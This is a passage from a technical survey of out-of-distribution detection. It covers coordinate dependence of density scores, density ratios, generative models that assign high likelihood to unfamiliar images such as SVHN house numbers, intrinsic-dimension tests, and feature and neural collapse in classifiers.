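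Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) raise a different objection to typical sets in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They consider a long sequence of independent draws, each with a 75% chance of being a one and a 25% chance of being a zero. The typical set contains the sequences with close to 75% ones and excludes the all-ones sequence, even though it is the most probable sequence. Replacing one ordinary member of the typical set with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability. With 100 draws, the all-ones sequence is 3²⁵ times, or about 850 billion times, as probable as any particular sequence with 75 ones. More than one small set therefore holds nearly all the probability, and being outside one of them is not enough reason to call the all-ones sequence an anomaly. The objection concerns probabilities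 of discrete outcomes, so a change of coordinates cannot answer it.

### The density of an encoder's features

The change-of-variables formula requires an invertible f. An encoder that turns 3,072 pixel values into 384 features is not invertible, and its Jacobian has 384 rows and 3,072 columns, so it has no determinant. The density at a feature vector z depends on every image that the encoder maps to z. The co-area formula, which *A Probabilistic Basis for Low-Rank Matrix Learning* (2025) describes as an extension of change of variables to smooth maps that are neither invertible nor linear, handles this case. *Determinism of Randomness* (2025), on image generators, uses it to derive a density of this form:

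p′(z) = ∫ p(x) / √det(J(x)J(x)ᵀ) dS(x), over all x with E(x) = z

Here dS measures length, area or their higher-dimensional counterpart on the set of inputs that share the features z. If the encoder is invertible, that set is a single point and the integral reduces to the earlier formula.

Suppose x has a standard Gaussian distribution in the plane, and the only feature is its distance r from the centre. The inputs with the same r form a circle of length 2πr, on which p(x) = exp(−r²/2)/(2π) and the square root in the integral is 1. The density of r is therefore r·exp(−r²/2), which peaks at r = 1. If the feature is r² instead, the square root is 2r and the density is ½exp(−r²/2), which peaks at r = 0. Both features hold the same information, but ranking points by density makes the centre the most anomalous place near the data if the feature is r, and the most normal if it is r².

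For the CIFAR-10 encoder, the images that share a feature vector typically form a surface of 3,072 − 384 = 2,688 dimensions. Nobody has a formula for this surface or knows p(x) on it. The square root is also slow to compute. In *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning*, Cvitkovic and Koliander (2019) needed one backward pass per feature, which would be 384 passes per image for an encoder of this size. To save time, they computed it for only a fraction of the images, but training was still about eight times slower than usual.

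Normalizing flows avoid this heavy computation because the Jacobian determinant of a chain of invertible layers is the product of the layers' determinants. This product rule fails when a layer drops dimensions. Suppose one layer doubles the second of two variables and the next keeps only the first. Their volume factors are 2 and 1, which multiply to 2, but the combined map only keeps the first variable, so its factor is 1. Some methods compute a density directly from an encoder's Jacobian, but *Beyond Generative Priors* (2026) notes that this matrix is often too large for an exact calculation.

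Engineers usually skip the integral and fit a density to a sample of feature vectors. This assumes that the features have a density, but they may not. For example, if the input to a ReLU unit follows a standard Gaussian, half of the probability of its output sits exactly at zero. An interval of width 0.001 starting at zero then has an average density of about 500, and the average grows without limit as the interval narrows. The same problem arises if the features lie on a thin subset of the space. A circle has no area, so points on a circle have no ordinary density in the plane. A Gaussian fitted in the plane would still return a number for every point, and nothing in its output would show that the density it estimates does not exist. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) explains that a density can be defined on the subset itself, in this case as probability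 per unit of length along the circle. Defining it again requires choosing a unit of volume.

### Is the principle too strong?

Someone could accept all the mathematics and still reject the invariance principle. Most of the maps in Le Lan and Dinh's proofs are contrived, and Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely design input features to mislead a detector. They reply that data have already gone through many unexamined transformations, such as the tuning of a camera's sensor or the method used to shrink an image.

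Proposition 2 also implies that a detector that uses only the distribution and satisfies the principle must flag either every input or none. For any two inputs, some map swaps them and leaves the distribution unchanged, so the detector must classify both the same way. This could mean that the principle is too strict or, as Le Lan and Dinh conclude, that the distribution alone does not determine which inputs are anomalies. In either case, a useful detector needs information beyond the distribution.

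Some problems justify a particular unit of volume. In *Dynamical uncertainty geometry for nonlinear transport*, Tommei (2026) points out that a region of highest density is ambiguous until one chooses a reference volume, and that changing this volume can change how points rank by density. Tommei considers Liouville volume a natural choice for the motion of satellites and asteroids. This is volume in the space of positions and momenta, and the laws of motion preserve it. A density relative to Liouville volume has a physical meaning, and converting that density correctly to other coordinates doesn't change the ranking.

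The iris measurements have a weaker justification of the same kind, because a botanist chose them. Learned features usually have none, because their unit of volume is a by-product of training for another task. The principle is too strong to apply to all data, but the objection to density scores is strongest for learned features.

### Whether anomalies lie outside the support

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the region where its density is above zero. Zhang and colleagues point out that no invertible change of coordinates can move a point into or out of the support, because zero divided by any determinant is still zero. If all anomalies lie outside the support, a perfect density model detects every one of them in any coordinates. They find this assumption about anomalies plausible for standard tests. For example, even an infinite sample from the distribution behind CIFAR-10, a dataset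 of animal and vehicle images, should not include a cropped photograph of a house number. They acknowledge that nobody can test the assumption.

They also show that if the supports do overlap, no detector can be perfect, and a worse model of the normal data can be a better detector. In one experiment, they treated a trained flow model as the true distribution, drew 40,000 images from it and briefly trained a second flow on them. The second model fitted the distribution less well, but it distinguished those images from celebrity photographs with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true density.

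Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images makes the density positive everywhere, so the support includes house numbers. If the noise is very slight, though, the density at a house number would be so small that only an extreme change of coordinates could raise it above that of an ordinary image. In many dimensions, a change of coordinates can easily produce large factors. For example, halving all lengths near one image multiplies its density by 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵.

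The more practical difficulty is that a fitted model may assign probability to images that never occur. Zhang and colleagues imagine a million equally likely normal images and 10,000 images that never occur. If a model wrongly gives 1% of the probability to the second group, each image in that group becomes slightly more probable than a normal one. The average log-likelihood of normal images falls by only 0.01, so the error would be hard to detect with the usual measure of fit. They argue that errors of this kind cause the high densities that image models give to unfamiliar data, which the next section describes.

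Separate supports are also more plausible for some anomalies than for others. Images of house numbers and animals differ in almost every pixel, but some virginica flowers are hard to tell from versicolor. Even supports that are separate in the input space may overlap after encoding. The argument that points outside the support stay outside it applies only to invertible maps, whereas an encoder can give a novel input the same features as a normal one.

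### Density ratios

Dividing the density of normal data by a second density, q(x), removes the dependence on coordinates. Both densities change by the same factor, so it cancels:

p′(z) / q′(z) = (p(x) / |det J(x)|) / (q(x) / |det J(x)|) = p(x) / q(x)

Here q is the density of the anomalies, and a low ratio indicates an anomaly. In the example with density 2x, let q be uniform over x. The ratio is then 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.2 at x = 0.1. In the coordinate z = x⁴, the data density at these points is about 0.62 and 50, and q′ is about 0.34 and 250, so the ratios are still 1.8 and 0.2.

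An ordinary density score is a ratio with an unstated q, which is uniform in whatever coordinates the detector uses. Writing out the ratio makes the choice of q explicit. Scoring by the density of z assumes that anomalies are uniform over z, so their density over x is 4x³ and they gather near x = 1. This is why 0.9 looked suspicious in that version. *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes choosing a representation and choosing a reference distribution as largely equivalent.

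It is also possible to estimate a ratio without estimating either density. Chan and colleagues train a classifier to separate normal data from examples of anomalies. If c is the probability of "anomaly" that the classifier gives to an input, and π is the share of anomalies in its training data, then by Bayes' theorem

p(x) / q(x) = (1 − c)/c × π/(1 − π)

If normal and anomalous inputs are equally common, an input with c = 0.2 is four times as likely to be normal as anomalous.

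Kasieczka and colleagues compared a normalizing flow, which estimates density, and an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs its input, with a classifier trained to separate normal data from a mixture containing 10% anomalies. The normal data came from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, and the anomalies came from the same Gaussian with the mean of each variable shifted by 1. In the original coordinates, the flow and the autoencoder both performed reasonably. Both failed when each variable was replaced by its cumulative probability, which makes the normal data uniform. Under another change of coordinates, they ranked normal points as more anomalous than the anomalies. The classifier performed equally well in all three versions, but the comparison favors it because its training data included anomalies.

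When real examples are missing, researchers have to guess q. They have used corrupted copies of the training data, the distribution implied by a general-purpose image compressor, and a broad collection of images. If the guess is right, the ratio is the best possible score, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If it is wrong, the ranking can be as misleading as one from a bad choice of coordinates. In the example, guessing 4x³ instead of a uniform q reverses the order of 0.9 and 0.1, even though the ratio is invariant to a change of coordinates under either guess.

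Anomaly detection requires some assumption about the anomalies, even when the distribution of normal data is known perfectly. Zhang and colleagues proved that for essentially any score that reduces an input to one number, some other input distribution has exactly the same distribution of scores as the normal data, so the score separates the two no better than chance. For example, take points from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian and flip the sign of the second variable whenever the two signs differ. The resulting points lie only in the two quadrants where the signs match, but flipping a sign does not change a point's density under the original Gaussian, so a density score has an AUROC of 0.5.

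The cancellation also requires both densities to pass through the same invertible map. A density ratio computed from features does not depend on how the network scales or bends them, but it reflects only the information they retain. *DISCERN* (2026) notes that an invertible transformation applied afterwards cannot recover information the encoder has already lost.

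## Generative models that give unfamiliar images high density

A generative model that keeps every pixel value can estimate the density of the whole image, which avoids losing information in an encoder. This density still depends on the choice of coordinates. In 2018, two groups tested this approach and found that some unfamiliar images got a far higher density than normal ones.

### How a normalizing flow computes a density

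A normalizing flow sends an image x through a chain of invertible layers to a list z = f(x) of the same length. The model assumes that z follows a standard Gaussian, with density p_Z. If J(x) is the Jacobian of f, the change-of-variables formula gives

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

This quantity is the log-likelihood of x, and training adjusts the layers to raise its average over the training images.

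For a small colour photograph, J(x) has 3,072 rows and columns, and the determinant of an arbitrary matrix of that size is slow to compute. Many flows therefore use affine coupling layers, which have simple Jacobians. Such a layer splits the variables into two groups, a and b. It copies the first group and changes the second, using two functions s and t that a neural network computes from the first:

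y_a = x_a
y_b = (x_b + t(x_a)) × exp(s(x_a))

Because y_a equals x_a, anyone with the output can recompute s and t and undo the change. The log determinant is the sum of the outputs of s. Later layers change the variables that earlier ones copied.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, and a flow has one layer with t(x_a) = −x_a and s(x_a) = 2. The layer subtracts the first pixel from the second and multiplies the difference by e², or about 7.4. Pixels of 1 and 1.1 become z = (1, 0.74), where the Gaussian density is 0.073. Multiplying this by e² gives the image a density of 0.54. Pixels of 1 and 2 become (1, 7.4), which gives a density of about 10⁻¹². In effect, the layer predicts that the second pixel will match the first, and the density is high when that prediction is accurate.

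### How a diffusion model computes one

Training a diffusion model involves gradually adding noise to images until only noise remains. At each noise level, a network learns the gradient of the log density of the noisy images, which points in the direction in which density rises fastest. To generate an image, the model starts from noise and uses these gradients to remove it step by step.

The steps are usually random. However, *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) shows that a deterministic process, dx/dt = v(x, t), has the same distribution of images at every noise level. The velocity v comes from the network's gradients. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) points out that this process is a continuous version of a normalizing flow. Each image follows a smooth path to a point x_T in the noise, and the path also runs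 backwards. Instead of adding a log determinant for each layer, we add up the rate at which the flow expands volume along the path, which is the divergence of v:

log p(x) = log p_T(x_T) + ∫₀ᵀ ∇·v(x_t, t) dt

Here p_T is the Gaussian density of the noise. The formula is exact for the deterministic process, but a computer has to approximate the path with a finite number of steps.

### House numbers and photographs

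In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a set of cropped photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so lower values mean higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and SVHN images averaged 2.389. Over 3,072 pixel values, this difference means that Glow assigns a typical SVHN image about 10⁹⁹⁴ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

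Glow trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, gave 2.958 bits per dimension for clothing and 1.833 for handwritten digits, so the digits had the higher density. Under the CIFAR-10 model, images of a single uniform colour had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension. A Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density, so the effect did not run in both directions. The effect also appeared in other kinds of model, including variational autoencoders and PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it.

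Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, found the same result independently. Using Glow's density as the anomaly score, they measured an AUROC of 0.075 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Reversing the ranking would have raised this to 0.925, but it would have failed on small ImageNet photographs, for which the original ranking scored 0.938. For CIFAR-10 photographs turned upside down, the AUROC was 0.506, so the density hardly distinguished them from upright ones.

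Choi and colleagues proposed training five models and scoring each image by the average of their log-likelihoods minus the variance, which penalises images on which the models disagree. The AUROC rose to 1.00 for SVHN and 0.997 for CelebA, the celebrity photographs, but stayed at 0.504 for the upside-down images. The penalty matters, because Nalisnick and colleagues averaged the likelihoods of five Glow models without one and saw almost no change. Choi and colleagues could not fully explain why their score worked. In a test on Gaussian data, it still ranked the centre as the most normal point, although draws from a high-dimensional Gaussian almost never land there.

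*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* proposed an early explanation based on that property of Gaussians, that the unfamiliar images lie in regions of high density outside the typical set. Its test detected several of the difficult data sets. Measurements by Choi and colleagues complicate this account. For 3,072 variables, the typical distance from the centre is √3072, or about 55.4. Their models placed CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA images at average distances between 42 and 54, so even the normal images lay too close to the centre. Scoring images by how much their distance differed from 55.4 gave an AUROC of 0.744 for SVHN and only 0.229 for CelebA.

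### Lower variance and lower entropy

Nalisnick and colleagues explained the result by comparing the variances of the data sets. The pixels of SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar means, but SVHN's vary less. Summed over pixel positions, the variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. If two distributions have the same mean, a second-order approximation to the difference in average log density is

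½ tr( H (Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR) )

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at the mean. For a version of Glow whose Jacobian determinant is the same for every image, they showed that this expression favours SVHN whatever the values of the trained weights. Experiments with that version agreed. Making the images greyer, which reduces their variance, also raised their likelihood.

The same thing happens in one dimension when the model is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and the unfamiliar data have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The unfamiliar points lie closer to the peak on average, so their average log density is higher than that of samples from the model by ½(1 − 0.25) = 0.375.

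*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) attributes the effect to entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If images come from a distribution q, their average log density under the model p is

−H(q) − KL(q‖p)

where H(q) is the entropy of q and KL(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the distributions match and grows as they differ. In the example, the narrower Gaussian has a lower entropy by 0.693, while the mismatch costs only 0.318, which leaves the same advantage of 0.375.

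Both accounts explain why simple images get higher density and why the effect is not symmetric, but they depend on the model giving the unfamiliar images some density in the first place. If CIFAR-10's true distribution never produces a house number, a perfect model would give house numbers zero density, and the divergence would be infinite however low their entropy. The density that real models give these images must therefore come from how the models are trained or designed.

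### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

The training objective does not prevent a model from giving unfamiliar images high density. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, proved that any bounded density can be changed to give a finite set of chosen images an arbitrarily high density, without changing the density at any training image. To do this, one can draw a ball around each training image, small enough that the balls together hold less than half of the probability, then leave the density inside them unchanged and move the remaining probability into tiny regions around the chosen images. The smaller those regions are, the higher the density there. The average log-likelihood of the training set stays the same, so the model's design must determine where the rest of the density goes.

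Kirichenko and colleagues then examined what coupling layers learn. A common design splits the pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so each layer predicts half of them from their immediate neighbours. Accurate predictions produce a high density, as in the two-pixel example. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours in almost any picture, so a flow trained on clothing could predict the pixels of handwritten digits just as easily. Large patches of one colour are the easiest to predict, which explains why house numbers and uniform images receive such high densities.

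They also found a less obvious mechanism by making each layer predict one half of the image, top or bottom, from the other. The first layer of a flow trained on clothing predicted the bottom half of a digit poorly, as expected. The next two layers reproduced their halves almost perfectly, because the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half and the second layer decoded it. This encoding works for digits as well as for clothes.

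When the researchers narrowed the networks inside the coupling layers so that they could not simply copy pixels, the flow trained on clothing gave digits a lower density than clothes. A flow trained on celebrity photographs improved too, but still gave house numbers a slightly higher density than faces. Flows could separate two data sets when the training objective explicitly lowered the likelihood of one of them, so a lack of capacity does not explain the failure.

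This account is more convincing than an explanation from summary statistics because it identifies a mechanism that has been tested by intervention. Its main limit is that it depends on coupling layers, which PixelCNN, variational autoencoders and diffusion models don't have. Their failures need another explanation, possibly a related one.

### Errors in the model and regions of small volume

Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to errors in the fitted model, which do not depend on coupling layers. But models trained on CIFAR-10 do not generate images of house numbers, and a model that wrongly gave such images even 1% of its probability would generate one in about every hundred draws.

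Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, offer a solution based on volume. A region can have a very high density and almost no probability if it is thin enough. They illustrate this with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions, whose centres are far apart:

- the normal component has weight 1 − δ and standard deviations σ, σ and ε
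- the rare component has weight δ and standard deviations ε, σ and ε

If ε is small, the normal component is a flat disc and the rare one is a needle. The peak density of a Gaussian in three dimensions is its weight divided by (2π)^(3/2), about 15.75, times the product of its standard deviations. With σ = 1, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the peaks are

normal: 0.99 / (15.75 × 1 × 1 × 0.001) ≈ 63
rare: 0.01 / (15.75 × 0.001 × 1 × 0.001) ≈ 635

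The needle's peak density is about ten times the disc's, although only 1% of draws come from the needle. Dividing each shape's share of the draws by its peak density gives a measure of its volume, which is 1,000 times smaller for the needle.

The difference can be much larger for images. A needle varies in one direction and a disc in two, and each direction in which a component doesn't vary multiplies its density by σ/ε. If two components differed by 100 directions and σ/ε were only 10, the one that varies in fewer directions could have a weight of 10⁻⁵⁰, too small for it ever to be sampled in practice, and still be about 10⁵⁰ times as dense as the other.

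This also explains why models give high density to unfamiliar images that are simpler than their training data, but not to ones that are more varied. Simple images vary in fewer ways, so they can lie in a thin region that holds almost no probability even at high density. More varied images would fill a larger volume, so if a model gave them high density, it would generate them.

Kamkari and colleagues reject the idea that a poor fit to CIFAR-10 explains the effect, because the models also give their own samples lower density than house numbers. When they used density to distinguish a model's imitations of CIFAR-10 from real images of house numbers, the AUROC was 0.014 for a flow and 0.000 for a diffusion model.

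Even so, in both accounts the true density of a house number is about zero, so the model's high value is an error. The geometric account shows that this error may involve so little probability that the model is otherwise a good fit. It does not explain why the thin, dense region should contain house numbers in particular. Kamkari and colleagues explain this by flows' preference for local pixel patterns, and they suspect that other models behave similarly.

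### Combining density with intrinsic dimension

Kamkari and colleagues base a test on the geometric account, using the local intrinsic dimension at a point, which is the number of independent directions in which data vary nearby. This dimension is one for the needle and two for the disc. They accept an input as normal only if both its density and its local intrinsic dimension are above their thresholds, so an input with high density but low dimension counts as OOD.

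For a flow, they estimate the dimension from the Jacobian of the inverse map, which turns z back into an image. Its singular values measure how far the image moves when z changes slightly along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The estimate is the number of singular values above a cutoff. For a diffusion model, they make many slightly noisy copies of the image and collect the gradients that the network computes for them. Near a thin surface, these gradients point back towards it at right angles, which reveals the directions in which the data do not vary. Subtracting the number of those directions from the number of pixel values gives the dimension.

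Choosing the cutoff requires no examples of anomalies. Kamkari and colleagues set it so that the average dimension of 80 training images matches an estimate made from those images' nearest neighbours in the training set. For the flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, calibrating the cutoff this way gave an AUROC of 0.936, compared with about 0.73 for a fixed cutoff.

The table gives their AUROC results for density alone and for the combined test. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

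| Training data | OOD data | Flow, density | Flow, combined | Diffusion, density | Diffusion, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.485 | 0.491 | 0.452 | 0.458 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

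The combined test largely fixes the failures on digits and house numbers. It barely helps with Tiny ImageNet, whose photographs are about as complex as CIFAR-10's but show other kinds of objects. With the same flow, the combined test had an AUROC of 0.562 on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in a hundred other classes. Intrinsic dimension can help detect images that are too simple, but photographs of unfamiliar objects aren't necessarily simple.

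The AUROC calculation also favours the combined test. For each false-alarm rate, it uses the pair of thresholds that catches the most OOD images, and an operator could not find that pair without examples of OOD images. Setting the dimension threshold to zero reduces the combined test to the density test, so the combined AUROC can never be lower than the AUROC for density alone.

Numerical error in computing the density does not explain the diffusion model's failures. Kamkari and colleagues normally used 25 steps to follow each path, and when they used more, the model still gave images of house numbers higher density than CIFAR-10 photographs.

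### Detectors that use reconstruction

A diffusion model can also detect anomalies without computing a density. One method adds noise to an image, uses the model to restore it, and measures how much the result differs from the original. Images unlike the training data should be harder to restore. In the comparison by Kamkari and colleagues, this method had an AUROC of 0.876 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.630 against CelebA, both slightly below the combined test. It did better on FashionMNIST against MNIST, with 0.970. The method relies on a separate pretrained network, in addition to the diffusion model, to compare images.

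Newer and larger diffusion models still have this problem. Li and colleagues tested the Diffusion Transformer, trained on ImageNet to generate images of 256 × 256 pixels. They used its training loss as the anomaly score. This loss approximates a bound on the log-likelihood and measures how well the model removes noise. The score worked reasonably well on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, but failed badly on photographs of textures. The model often restored noisy textures accurately, although it had not trained on that data set. Coupling layers similarly predict local patterns well in unfamiliar images.

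### When a better model is a worse detector

Li and colleagues also trained flows of different sizes on celebrity photographs and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows that assigned the lowest likelihoods to new celebrity photographs were poor detectors. But a better fit to normal data did not reliably improve detection, since AUROC eventually fell as the likelihood of those photographs rose further.

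They give a one-dimensional example in which even the perfect model is not the best detector. Normal points X come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD points Y from one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. Under the true density of the normal data, a point looks more anomalous the farther it is from 0. The AUROC is therefore the probability that |Y| > |X|, which holds when Y − X and Y + X have the same sign. These two quantities are independent Gaussians, each with mean 2 and variance 2. Each is positive with probability Φ(√2) ≈ 0.921, where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard Gaussian. Therefore

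AUROC = 0.921² + 0.079² ≈ 0.855

If the model is instead a Gaussian centred at μ, moving μ far to the left makes points look more anomalous the farther right they are, so the AUROC approaches the probability that Y > X, which is 0.921. With μ at only −1, it is already 0.919. The true density is less accurate because it gives −2 and 2 the same score, even though nearly all points around −2 are normal.

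The wrong model scores higher than the true one only because the direction of its error was chosen with knowledge of where the OOD points were. If the OOD points had a mean of −2 instead, the true model would still score 0.855, while the shifted model's score would approach 0.079. The example shows that likelihood on normal data is the wrong measure for choosing a detector, since the best ranking depends on the ratio of the normal density to the anomaly density.

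### Density after feature extraction

The failures on images come partly from using pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows trained on tables of measurements gave normal data the higher likelihood. They also trained flows on 1,792 features from EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet. With SVHN or CelebA as the normal data, the AUROC was close to 1 against both of the other data sets. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, it was 0.73 against SVHN, far above the results for pixels but still weak for telling animals and vehicles from house numbers. The smaller number of variables is unlikely to explain the improvement, since 1,792 is more than half of the 3,072 pixel values in an image. A more likely reason is that EfficientNet's features describe objects instead of local colour patterns, because it was trained to distinguish a thousand classes.

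## What classifier training discards, and where novel inputs land

A classifier's features describe objects better than pixels do, but training only requires them to tell the training classes apart. Garrepalli, Fern and Dietterich (2022) point out in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* that about log₂ k bits of information are enough to identify the right one of k classes. That is under two bits for three classes, while a CIFAR-10 image takes up 24,576 bits. The encoder may keep some of the remaining information, but keeping it does little to reduce the loss. Researchers call it feature collapse when different inputs get the same or nearly the same features.

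Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks). It reached 95% accuracy, and they then gave it pictures of dogs. In a plot of the two main directions of variation, the dogs covered almost the same area as the cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. They also confirmed their car-and-truck example in an experiment, where a small network trained on those two classes labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

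A small linear model shows how training can produce this. Suppose each input has two measurements. The first, x₁, is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second, x₂, is mean-zero noise unrelated to the class. The encoder computes one feature, z = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, and training penalises large weights. A nonzero a₂ would add noise to the feature and increase the penalty, so the best choice is a₂ = 0. An input at (1, 50) then gets the same feature as an ordinary one at (1, 0), even if it lies far from the training data. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for linear models with any number of variables.

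The same group had already proved a more general result about training sets in which every image belongs to one domain, such as X-rays. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, divide an input x into features x_y that determine the class and independent features x_d that mark the domain. They assume that training minimises

I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and β sets the balance between compressing the input and predicting the label y. Keeping x_d would raise the first term without helping to predict the training labels. The best features that still suffice for classification therefore satisfy I(x_d; z) = 0, so they contain nothing about the domain. As an illustration, the paper suggests that a classifier might label Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur because colour never mattered in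 training.

Ordinary classifier training does not include the term I(x; z), so a real network can keep information that does not help reduce its loss. The theorem describes a limit that training may approach without reaching.

### Neural collapse

A more regular kind of collapse develops when training continues after the network already classifies every training image correctly. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described it in 2020 and named it neural collapse. It has four parts:

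1. The features of each class shrink towards the class mean, so the covariance within classes approaches zero.
2. The class means move to equal distances from their common centre, with the same angle between every pair.
3. The output weights for each class line up with that class's mean, measured from the centre.
4. The classifier ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest.

With C classes, the cosine of the angle in the second step is −1/(C − 1). Three class means form an equilateral triangle, with 120° between them at the centre, and four form a regular tetrahedron. This is the widest angle that all pairs can share. If C unit vectors are separated by a common angle θ, their sum has squared length C + C(C − 1)cos θ. This can't be negative, so cos θ can't be below −1/(C − 1).

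At that limit the vectors add up to zero, so they span only C − 1 directions. Dietterich's network has six classes and 384 features. Under full collapse, its training data would vary in five directions and be constant in the other 379. The output weights would lie in the same five directions. A novel image could be detected if it landed between the class means or moved away in one of the 379 unused directions. It could also land on a class mean, where no score computed from these features would detect it. Training on familiar images does not determine which of these happens.

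Real networks usually collapse only partly. According to *MahaVar* (2026), which builds a detector on this geometry, full collapse requires long training, but the pattern begins to appear earlier in many kinds of network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) write in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* that collapse often occurs on the training images but not on test images. A detector whose threshold is set on the training images could then flag many new images of familiar classes as anomalies.

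### Novelty in directions of low variance

The theorem in *Beyond the Class Subspace* concerns the nearest-neighbour score on partly collapsed features. It splits a feature vector into a part inside the class subspace, the few directions in which the training data vary most, and a remainder z⊥. It needs two conditions:

- The remainder is small, with an average ‖z⊥‖² of at most τ². The proof needs this for unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones.
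- Inside the class subspace, familiar and unfamiliar inputs differ by at most about ε.

The conclusion is a bound on the difference between the two distributions of scores:

W₁ ≤ ε + 4τ²

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the minimum average amount that scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. If ε and τ are both small, familiar and unfamiliar inputs get similar scores.

The bound is wrong as printed, although a corrected version leads to the same conclusion. Suppose every training image equals its class mean, and every novel image is 0.1 away from one, at right angles to the class subspace. Then ε is 0, τ is 0.1, and the bound is 0.04. But the scores are 0 for familiar images and 0.1 for novel ones, so W₁ is 0.1, which is above the bound. The proof mixes squared and unsquared distances, and the second term should grow in proportion to τ, not τ².

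In the same example, the AUROC is 1 because every novel image scores higher than every familiar one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a small gap between two distributions does not imply poor detection unless the gap is also small compared with the spread of the familiar scores.

The Mahalanobis distance accounts for that spread by dividing the squared deviation in each direction by the variance in that direction. A deviation of 0.1 in a direction with variance 0.0001 adds 0.1²/0.0001 = 100 to the squared distance. However, engineers often add a constant to every variance to keep the covariance matrix's inverse stable. With a constant of 0.01, the same deviation adds only about 1. Yang, Kar and colleagues argue that the Mahalanobis distance therefore fails too if unfamiliar inputs also stay close to the class subspace.

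Their experiments used eight data sets, each limited to one kind of image: colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite views, clothing, food, rocks, yoga poses and waste. They held out about a third of the classes in each and trained a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, on the others. The network had already trained on ImageNet. To measure collapse they used the effective rank,

r = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

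where pᵢ is the share of the variance in the i-th direction. If the variance is spread equally over n directions, r equals n. On six data sets, r was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of training classes. It was about 13 times that number for waste and 62 times for rocks, whose images vary much more within each class.

The condition on unfamiliar inputs was only roughly met. In 38 of 40 data splits, OOD images had a larger average component outside the class subspace than familiar images. The suppressed directions therefore still contained some evidence of novelty, which may be why the Mahalanobis distance remained one of the best scores.

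### Restoring the lost directions with a teacher

To remedy this, Yang, Kar and colleagues add a second task to training. They use DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels on varied pictures, as a "teacher" whose weights stay fixed. For each training image, they take the teacher's features and remove the directions that separate the class means. The network must predict what is left, which includes style and other variation within classes. The loss is the usual classification loss plus one minus the cosine similarity between the prediction and the target. After training, they discard the teacher and the part of the network that makes this prediction.

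The table gives their average FPR95 for the ResNet-50. As in the work of Zhang and colleagues, FPR95 here is the percentage of normal images flagged. "Other domains" includes digits, house numbers and chest X-rays.

| Score | Other domains, ordinary training | Other domains, with teacher | Held-out classes, ordinary training | Held-out classes, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 25.6 | 13.9 | 70.1 | 59.1 |
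| Nearest neighbour | 35.0 | 22.7 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Largest softmax probability | 51.3 | 42.2 | 73.0 | 66.7 |

The effective rank rose in 39 of the 40 splits, for example from 4.5 to 47.0 for yoga poses. The remedy helped much less when the trained network was itself a DINOv2 model. Its Mahalanobis FPR95 on other domains fell only from 22.3% to 21.5%, perhaps because the teacher provided little new information.

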